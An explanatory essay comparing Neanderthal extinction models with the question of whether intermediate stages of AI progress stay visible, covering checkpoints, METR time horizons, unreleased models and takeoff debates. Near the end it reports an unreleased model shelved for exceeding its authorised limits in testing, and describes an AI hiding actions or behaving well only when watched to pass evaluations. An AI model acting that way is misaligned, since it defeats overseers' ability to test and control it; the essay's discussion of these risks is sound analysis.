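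Kolodny and Feldman also question the archaeological case that modern humans were superior to Neanderthals. Art and complex tools became much more common in Europe around the time modern humans replaced Neanderthals. But before then, both species made indistinguishable tools in the Levant, and the full range of these new habits reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that modern humans' expansion and their contact with Neanderthals may have caused the burst of invention, rather than resulted from it.

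### The danger of being few

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, left modern humans out of their model. They gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, with random variation in births, deaths and the ratio of boys to girls. They then added inbreeding and Allee effects, which are the difficulties of living in a sparse population, such as finding a mate or enough helpers.

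With inbreeding as harmful as it is in living people, only the populations of 50 were in danger. Allee effects were far more destructive. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

*E* = *p*₀ × *N*/(*N* + *A*),

where *N* is the number of people, *A* is the strength of the Allee effect, and *p*₀ is the share who would give birth without it. The researchers set *p*₀ at 33%, or one birth every three years. With 1,000 people, all ten simulated populations died out once *A* reached 301. At that strength the share falls to 33% × 1,000/1,301, or about 25%, which means one birth every four years. Average intervals among recent hunter-gatherers run from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a quite ordinary birth rate could have been fatal.

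However, nobody has measured *A* for any human population, so the model shows only that such an extinction was possible. Neanderthal numbers had also been low since about 400,000 years ago, so if bad luck alone killed them off, it was a coincidence that they died out just after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans made the existing dangers worse by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from each other. In that case, our ancestors contributed to the extinction without being better at anything than Neanderthals were.

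New DNA evidence complicates this explanation. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Geneticists found almost no mating between relatives as close as first cousins. *Nu erau condamnați genetic*, a Romanian news article by Playtech on the same research, adds that genetic diversity did not clearly fall before Neanderthals disappeared. These results fit the finding that inbreeding alone was not enough to cause extinction, but they count against the idea that these groups had become isolated. Isolation may have been worse elsewhere, since some Neanderthals in Siberia did have closely related parents.

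### Competition and numbers

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulated Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* in an Ice Age Eurasia with changing temperatures and vegetation. The two species could migrate, compete for food and interbreed, and Timmermann could switch each process on or off. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not eliminate Neanderthals everywhere. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when *H. sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

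The model does not include a cause for that advantage. Timmermann's institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, mentions better hunting, stronger resistance to disease and higher fertility as possible reasons. Better hunting might reflect greater intelligence, but the other two don't have to.

Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) describes a newer model, by Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, in which Neanderthals could die out even if modern humans had no better technology. The model simulated Europe from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. Neanderthals survived in 98% of the runs in which *H. sapiens* remained few, even when the environment changed severely. Their risk of extinction rose sharply when modern humans multiplied and spread. In hard times Neanderthals abandoned some areas, and modern humans then made it harder for them to return.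 Neanderthal groups that stayed in contact with each other lasted longest.

*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) gives the total number of runs. The 98% figure depends on which conditions the researchers chose to simulate, so it is not the chance that real Neanderthals would have survived without us.

In both models, climate alone was not enough to cause the extinction, and the arrival of *H. sapiens* was decisive. The models differ on whether modern humans had to be better at getting food, but this difference may be smaller than it looks. Vidal-Cordasco's team tried modern human populations of different sizes, and people who get more food from the same land can become more numerous. Larger populations could therefore result from the food-getting advantage in Timmermann's model. They could equally have come from a steady flow of migrants, as in Kolodny and Feldman's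 model.

### How a slight advantage adds up

Suppose that Europe can feed 10,000 people, of whom 100 are modern humans and 9,900 are Neanderthals. For every 100 children that Neanderthals raise to adulthood, the same number of modern parents raise 101. Because food limits the total to 10,000, one group can grow only if the other shrinks. If *s* is the modern humans' advantage, here 0.01, then after *t* generations

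modern humans / Neanderthals = (100/9,900) × (1 + *s*)ᵗ.

The table assumes 27 years per generation and treats the replacement as complete when the formula leaves less than one Neanderthal.

| Advantage per generation | Years until modern humans are half the population | Years until replacement is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 124,000 | 373,000 |
| 1% | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| 2% | 6,300 | 18,800 |
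| 5% | 2,500 | 7,600 |
| 10% | 1,300 | 3,900 |

If modern humans raised 1% more children than Neanderthals did, nobody would notice the difference in a lifetime, but Neanderthals would eventually disappear. For that to happen within 5,000 to 12,000 years, roughly the range of estimates for how long the two overlapped, modern humans would need to raise about 3% to 8% more children. That is a strong advantage by evolutionary standards, but it doesn't imply that modern humans were many times more intelligent.

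*Living on the edge* models the effect of lower survival on Neanderthals directly and gives even shorter times to extinction. In the model, if survival among the youngest children fell by just under 1.5%, Neanderthals died out in less than 2,000 years. With a fall of 0.4%, they died out in 10,000. A 10% fall, such as a new disease might cause, eliminated them much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

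The formula leaves out luck, which matters most in small populations. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that in groups of only hundreds or thousands of people, chance could have outweighed an advantage of 0.1% or perhaps even 1%. Modern humans could therefore have replaced Neanderthals even if the Neanderthals had a slight advantage, as long as enough migrants kept coming.

If modern humans replaced other human species because of a strong advantage, they should have increased almost steadily once established, whereas by chance alone they might have become common and then declined before taking over. UNIAN's *Неандертальці зникли не через клімат*, a Ukrainian news article, describes one possible reversal at Mandrin Cave in France, where archaeologists found a modern human child's tooth about 54,000 years old in layers that alternate with Neanderthal ones. But this is only weak evidence for chance,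 because the species occupying a single cave can change several times while one species spreads steadily across the continent.

### Absorbed as well as extinct

Neanderthals did not vanish completely. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some peoples of New Guinea, Australia and the Philippines also get a few per cent from Denisovans. Different people carry different stretches of Neanderthal DNA, so more of the Neanderthal genome survives across humanity than in any one person.

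According to UNIAN, Joshua Akey's team at Princeton found that modern humans and Neanderthals interbred in at least three periods, around 250,000 to 200,000, 120,000 to 100,000 and 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. The team also lowered its estimate of the effective Neanderthal population, roughly the number who were breeding, from 3,400 to 2,400. Akey compares the effect of modern humans on Neanderthals to waves slowly wearing away a beach.

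Some researchers therefore prefer to describe the Neanderthals' disappearance as absorption. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* represents this process as a series of small immigrations by modern humans into Neanderthal communities. If each immigration replaced 5% of a community's ancestry, for example, the Neanderthal share would fall to 10% after 45 rounds and to 1% after 90, even if modern humans had no advantage over Neanderthals. But the model assumes an unlimited supply of modern human immigrants, so, as in Kolodny and Feldman's simulation, the outcome depends largely on the assumption about migration.

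Modern humans may have absorbed many Neanderthals, even though people today carry only a small share of Neanderthal DNA. If 2,400 Neanderthals joined a population of 117,600 modern humans, the mixture would have 2% Neanderthal ancestry. With only 30,000 modern humans, the share would be about 7%. Estimates of the modern human population of Eurasia at the time range from 5,000 breeding individuals to millions of people. Natural selection may also have removed some Neanderthal DNA since then. Researchers therefore can't tell from the remaining share how many Neanderthals joined modern human groups and how many died without descendants.

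The late Neanderthals from Belgium and France offer a more direct test. If modern human immigrants had been diluting their communities, some of these Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Playtech reports that the geneticists found no sign of such ancestors, so dilution probably did not eliminate those groups. Neanderthals could still have left to join modern human communities, since their departure would leave no modern human DNA in the relatives who stayed behind.

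Interbreeding is some evidence against a very large mental difference between Neanderthals and modern humans. Some children with a Neanderthal parent must have grown up and raised families among modern humans, because their descendants are alive today. A very large mental difference would have made this harder, though we can't tell from the DNA how large the difference was.

The gap between living apes and humans is the same whether the last Neanderthals starved or were absorbed into *H. sapiens* through interbreeding. Their surviving DNA is scattered among people who all belong to *H. sapiens*, and no living population has a Neanderthal's body or upbringing, so even absorption removes an intermediate species from any comparison between living ones.

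### Species that never met us

*H. sapiens* can't have caused most of the earlier extinctions. *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* died out long before our species existed, and *H. erectus* may have disappeared without meeting us. *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) dates the last certain *H. erectus* fossils on Java to about 112,000 years ago and the arrival of *H. sapiens* there to about 60,000 years ago.

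In one study, researchers matched 2,754 dated archaeological records to a reconstruction of past climates. For each of six human species, they compared the climates it lived in during successive periods with the full range it lived in during its existence. For *H. erectus*, *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals, the range of climates narrowed suddenly in the last period before extinction. The area that *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals occupied did not shrink to match, so a loss of territory doesn't explain the narrowing in those two species.

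To test for vulnerability, Raia and colleagues compared the climates each species had occupied in an earlier period with those it faced in its last. All three extinct species were more vulnerable than *H. sapiens*. The researchers conclude that climate was the main cause of extinction in *Homo*, and that competition with us probably made matters worse for Neanderthals.

The case for *H. heidelbergensis* has weakened since then. The analysis counts late Chinese skulls from Dali and Jinniushan among the species' last members, but some researchers now group these with the Harbin skull, which belonged to a Denisovan. If they are right, part of the supposed extinction reflects how the fossils were classified. The extinction date of *H. erectus* is also uncertain, and the species could have survived until our ancestors arrived without leaving any later fossils that we have found.

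Raia and colleagues had too few fossils to include *H. floresiensis*, *H. luzonensis* or the Denisovans. *H. floresiensis* disappeared from the record about 50,000 years ago, not long after modern humans reached the region. That timing is suspicious, but it isn't evidence of how the species died out.

Suddendorf's suggestion that our ancestors helped to create their own apparent uniqueness therefore applies best to Neanderthals. Our ancestors may have wiped out the species most like themselves, but other causes had already wiped out many of the other species between apes and humans.

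### Competition among earlier hominins

Hominins could also have driven each other to extinction before we appeared. Fossils rarely record such encounters, so van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, looked for indirect signs of competition. As the number of similar species rises, new ones should form more slowly and existing ones should die out faster, because they compete more and leave less room for others.

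Van Holstein and Foley used 385 fossil occurrences to estimate when each species began and ended, allowing for fossils that nobody has found. For hominins as a whole, new species probably formed more slowly when many already existed, which fits competition for limited opportunities. Extinction showed no clear link with the number of species. They think climate may have played a larger part in extinction than in the formation of new species.

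*Homo* showed the opposite of the expected pattern. New species seem to have formed faster when more species were already alive (78% to 84% probability in the models that allowed for missing fossils). Extinction was faster when fewer species were alive (above 99% probability in the same models, but only 77% when the researchers used published fossil dates). In a University of Cambridge summary, van Holstein calls the pattern "almost unparalleled in evolutionary science".

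One possible explanation is technology. Stone tools and fire could have allowed new species of *Homo* to live in new ways or new places instead of competing with each other. An innovative species might later have displaced several others at once. *H. erectus* may have done this to earlier species of *Homo*, and *H. sapiens* may have done it much later to its own contemporaries.

The evidence for the extinction pattern is weaker than the 99% figure suggests. The models that allow for missing fossils place the end of both *H. erectus* and the Neanderthals around 10,000 years ago or later, long after the accepted dates of their last fossils. The models therefore put several extinctions close together that were probably tens of thousands of years apart. Such a cluster can produce the pattern without competition, because each loss leaves fewer species and the next loss then counts as a higher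 rate. One extinction among five species is a rate of 20%, but one among two is 50%. Van Holstein and Foley acknowledge that a shared cause such as climate could explain the result, and they did not test climate against competition.

### Survival is a poor test of intelligence

*H. erectus* lasted about 1.9 million years, over six times the roughly 300,000 years that *H. sapiens* has existed so far. *Paranthropus boisei*, with a brain only about a quarter larger than a chimpanzee's, lasted roughly a million years based on published fossil dates, which is about the average for a mammal species. Neanderthals lasted at least 360,000 years, also longer than we have so far.

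*H. erectus* lasted almost two million years, though its span would be shorter without its early African members, which some researchers treat as a separate species. We also don't know how long our own species will last. Still, it would be odd to call *H. erectus* a failure for disappearing after so long, or to judge its intelligence by its disappearance.

Survival is a poor test of a species' intelligence. Chimpanzees outlived the Neanderthals, although their brains have less than a third of the volume. They eat mainly fruit and live in African forests, so they had little reason to compete with Ice Age hunters. Neanderthals hunted many of the same animals as our ancestors and wanted the same shelters, so their similarity to us may have put them in more danger than any mental weakness.

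## Whether AI development keeps its intermediate stages visible

Neanderthals are extinct, so nobody can test their abilities, but anyone with an ordinary computer can still run GPT-2, an AI model from 2019. An AI model is a file of parameters, and a copy of the file behaves as the original did when its developer finished it. The stages on the way to very capable AI therefore need not disappear as *Homo erectus* did. But developers can delete old models, keep new ones secret or test them badly, and people who see only the remaining evidence could mistake gradual progress for a sudden jump.

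### Visible in what way, and to whom

A past stage of AI development is easiest to study if the model still exists and somebody can run it. Otherwise, there may be measurements of its abilities or results that its users kept. One kind of evidence can be available without the others. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't give the model a new problem or find out how often it fails.

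Developers can see more of the intermediate stages than outside evaluators or the public can. A developer can run its own models at any time and has the scores from every internal test. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, depend on what a developer shows them. The public has only the released products and any published scores.

| Model | Who can run it | Who has measured it | Who has used it |
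|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, a suite of small research models | Anyone | Anyone who wants to | Mostly researchers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a public Anthropic model | Anthropic, and customers while it is on sale | Anthropic and outside testers | The public |
| Model 4, an unreleased Anthropic model | Anthropic | Anthropic, which showed scores to METR | Anthropic's staff |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
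| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which published some results |

### Copies saved during training

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save part-way through training, are the closest thing in AI development to a complete fossil series. *Pythia* (2023) presents a suite of language models designed for studying checkpoints. Developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, so researchers can look up exactly which text came before each checkpoint. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 144 intermediate checkpoints. A comparable record of hominins would be 144 living specimens, spaced evenly since our line split from that of chimpanzees, which would let us test one for every 45,000 years.

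The Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo, whose three generations came out in February 2024, November 2024 and November 2025, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers released copies from every major stage of training, including the late stages, in which a model is trained to follow instructions and rewarded for good answers. Pythia's models never went through those late stages, which produce many of the abilities of current systems.

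Developers don't necessarily become more open over time. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores 41 model releases on a 24-point scale for how much their developers disclosed about pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Meta's Llama models scored 10, then 6, then 8, while the three OLMo generations scored 15, 17 and 17. The best-documented models also aren't the strongest. *Olmo 3* (2025) places its larger model a few points behind leading models whose parameters anyone can download, and the leading companies don't publish checkpoints of their best models.

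Checkpoints also record only how a single model learned. OpenAI changed much more than the length of training between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a copy of GPT-5 saved midway through training would not be GPT-4, just as a human child is not an *H. erectus*. Researchers need to give successive models the same tests to track progress between them.

### What the published scores look like

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work unattended.

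| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 table, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. The last figure is based on a new set of tasks, some of them far longer, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) comes from The Information. Changing the tasks can change the result considerably. For example, METR's *Task-Completion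 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 3.6 hours on the larger set of tasks METR adopted in January.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal puts the doubling time in the latest trend at 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that such a change raises annual growth from about 3.3 times to about 10 times. At the faster rate, a model with a tenth of the newest model's horizon is about a year old. Yudkowsky says evolution skipped the creature with a tenth of our impact. Measured by time horizon, AI has not skipped the equivalent stage, although a test score is not the same as impact.

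Epoch AI, a research group, combines 37 tests into one Capabilities Index, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 (March 2023), o1 142.3 (December 2024), GPT-5 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra 167 (September 2026). The index has risen faster since early 2024, but without a single large jump. OpenAI made all four models, but other companies have held the lead in between, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If the leading model disappeared, a rival of similar ability would still be available for comparison, whereas humans have had no comparably close species alongside them since the Neanderthals.

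Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more steeply. This test puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules. People can do this in every environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was 0.5% at launch in March 2026, 30% on 24 July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% on 3 September (GPT-6 Astra).

Claude Opus 5 scored about halfway between the March and September results. Without that score, AI might seem to have jumped from near-total failure to fair competence. A steep rise can therefore have visible intermediates, although the steps between them may be large.

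The comparison also depends on giving each model the same help. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a set-up that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. That was 37 points above its score with the other set-up, a larger gap than Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.

### Abilities that appear between two copies

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, apparently without a gradual rise. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring had caused much of the apparent jump. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step problem only if every step is right. If its chance of getting each step right is *p*, its chance of solving the problem is *p*¹⁰.

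| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, but anyone who sees only the second will think the ability appeared suddenly. The jump is real for a user who needs the whole problem solved, but a better measurement would have shown it coming.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues added another explanation in 2025. They trained small models many times on the same artificial tasks, changing only the random starting point. At a given size, some runs learned the task well and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Training only one model of each size could therefore show a sudden breakthrough that was partly luck. Companies rarely train their largest models more than once, so they can't easily tell how much of a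 sudden improvement is luck.

Some abilities do appear quickly within one training run. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) tested eight Pythia models on repeating nouns that had occurred earlier in a text. The skill arrived abruptly after about 1% of training, or roughly step 1,430 of 143,000. The tests used copies of the models saved at steps 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, so they dated the change without showing its intermediate stages. Later in training, the tested copies were up to 50,000 steps apart.

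The first saved copy may also come too late to show a skill being learned. *Output Dilution* (2026) follows the training of OLMoE, another open model, from a copy already trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pythia's models had been trained on only about 3 billion when they learned to repeat nouns. If OLMoE learned the skill after a similar amount of text, the earliest copy in the study already had it.

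### Models that stay inside the company

METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on several models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists four by the codenames given to METR. One dates from 2022, and Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training between July and October 2026. Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, against 174.5 for the public Claude Opus 5.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

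These internal models change how the record looks, but they have much less effect on the estimated rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone could support an account in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic document had put progress at 1.7 times its former speed, and that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included unreleased models. Both figures fall within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

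Whether Mythos was a jump depends on the index used to measure progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos brought more than eight months of progress, at the earlier rate, in two months. By AI Impacts' definition, that is a discontinuity of about half a year, far smaller than the ten-year discontinuities in the history of technology. The article also cautions that Mythos may simply have used more computing power than its predecessors, and that Anthropic may tune its models to its own tests. Todd notes that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index.

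Outsiders who gain access can't always pass on what they learn. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledges.

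Wording can also hide a stage. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Both versions can be accurate, but they give very different impressions of how far the company had come.

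OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a more complete gap in the public record. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The public learned this from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed. OpenAI still has the model's scores, but a sequence reconstructed from released products will go straight from GPT-6 Astra to whatever OpenAI releases next.

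Gaps in the fossil record depend on sediment, erosion and luck, and they can fall in any period. Gaps in the public record of AI development are mostly recent, because companies guard their latest models most closely. Many of these gaps close when companies release the models a few months later. Until then, outsiders know least about the models that matter most to a forecast.

### Models that companies retire

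A released model can disappear too. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its early model for writing computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred research papers had used it. The papers would have preserved its scores on existing tests, but without access to Codex nobody could have repeated the experiments or given it new tests. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers.

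In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the parameters of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models its staff use heavily, which should include some that never reach the public. Storing a model is cheap compared with offering it to customers, so other developers could easily do the same. However, a preserved model is visible only to people Anthropic allows to run it, and the promise may not outlast a bankruptcy or takeover.

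### Tests that can't tell the best models apart

In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. It fits a curve that can take the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

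Suppose that *β* is 1 and the longest tasks take people eight hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon will complete 67% of those tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon will complete 80%. On a set of ten such tasks, the second model will fail to beat the first about one time in three. METR runs each task six times, but this helps less than it might seem because the results are often the same. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run.

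METR does not test every model. In early September it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page among recent models without a time horizon, and it cautioned readers not to treat the series as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR has limited staff, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

The November update replaced a test that had become too easy, but it also included some that current models hardly pass. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. A test on which every model scores zero hides intermediate stages as well as one that every model passes, because a model that is nearly good enough gets the same score as one that is nowhere close. If a later model produces several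 useful evaluations, the ability will seem to have appeared all at once, unless METR also records how close the failures came.

### When a leader displaces its rivals

Competition can remove AI companies, as it may have removed some of our ancestors' closest relatives. In March 2024, Inflection AI released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Inflection, which had been one of the few companies near the frontier, stopped competing to build the best general chatbot, but its published scores remain.

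Leads can also last longer than people expect. In 2021 Christiano predicted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would lose ground to other companies that depend on AI, because rivals would copy products with such high profit margins. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. No AI developer has a lead like that yet, but one might gain it by using its own models to speed up its research.

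If the leading AI system displaced its rivals, the gap between it and the next best remaining system would grow, just as the gap between humans and their nearest living relatives grew when the Neanderthals died out. Dated scores and saved models would still show the stages that the leader had passed through. These records would become useless only in an extreme case, such as an AI killing everyone, which Yudkowsky fears.

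### How long precursors last

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect powerful AI to have precursors. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky guaranteed that even if AI took off abruptly, people could look back and find systems that had foreshadowed the last one. But a precursor might come only a few hours earlier, or might sit in a laboratory without doing anything important. Christiano expects precursors to come years earlier and to be in profitable use. He argues that if one system can improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have taken off first.

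Astral Codex Ten supports Christiano's view by citing the history of British economic output, where even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve. Yudkowsky agrees that total output tends to stay on its trend, and thinks this makes it a poor warning signal.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the coding tool Codex when it was new, and Christiano said it was not yet useful. He suggested that coding tools might earn less than $10 million a year at first and double that annually, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. Cursor alone passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025. Companies built and sold a long series of weaker tools, as Christiano expected, but revenue grew far faster than in his example. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in two would surprise him much, so the outcome hardly counts against him.

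In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano's estimate was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores from experimental models. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least twice Christiano's, so by Bayes' theorem the result should at least double the odds in favour of the view behind it. But weaker systems had already solved Olympiad problems, and AI can improve faster than expected without skipping intermediate stages. The result therefore counts more against Christiano's expectations about speed than against his belief that weaker systems come before stronger ones.

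**Research by AI.** Christiano also said that AI should pass through a stage at which people and AI together make progress on AI twice as fast as people would alone. METR's report on Anthropic describes something close to this. METR's best guess is that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae, METR very roughly attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. That share alone would make Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast as before.

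This is good evidence that the stage exists, although Christiano meant the whole field and METR studied one company. It is weak evidence that the public will notice such stages, because METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to reach its estimate and, thezvi writes, its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what anyone would plot on a graph of AI progress, and there is still no good answer.

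AI companies now earn a great deal from their intermediate models, and Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's "blockbuster" stock-market debut. Christiano predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Neither has happened yet, so he could still be right. He will be wrong if AI transforms the world while output is still growing at its usual rate.

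Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This suggests that very powerful AI is further away, which fits Christiano's view. But it also suggests that systems can score highly long before they have much effect, as Yudkowsky expects of precursors. The data fit both views because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the last stages, which nobody has observed yet.

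### Why a visible rise can still be fast

Even when every intermediate stage is visible, there can be little time to react. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will go from tasks that take people a week to tasks that take a working year in about 20 months. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares exponential progress to bacteria that double every hour. Ten hours before they fill a dish, they cover only about a thousandth of it. Their growth is visible and continuous, but most people would not think the dish worth watching until the last few hours.

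Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how AI research could shorten its own later stages. Early systems speed up research a little, and later ones do most of the work, so the last stages take much less time than the first. Christiano gave a numerical example of this in 2021. After AI has doubled the speed of research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. The total is

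6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

however many doublings there are. Shortages of chips, data or experiments would interrupt such a series at some point. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

In Christiano's example, the third doubling takes about six weeks and the fourth about three. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so doublings that short would end before a similar investigation could report on them. Precursors would exist, as Christiano expects, but people would identify them only afterwards, as Yudkowsky expects. Whether outsiders see an intermediate stage in time therefore depends on both how fast they can measure it and how smoothly AI improves.

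An intermediate stage can mislead people even if everyone sees it in time. Yudkowsky argues that before any AI can hide all its actions from its developers, another will be able to hide 95% of them. On his account, this earlier AI will do nothing suspicious because it expects the developers to catch the other 5%, so they will mistake it for a well-behaved system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its limits during testing, but a model that recognised the test and stayed within its limits until release would have passed.
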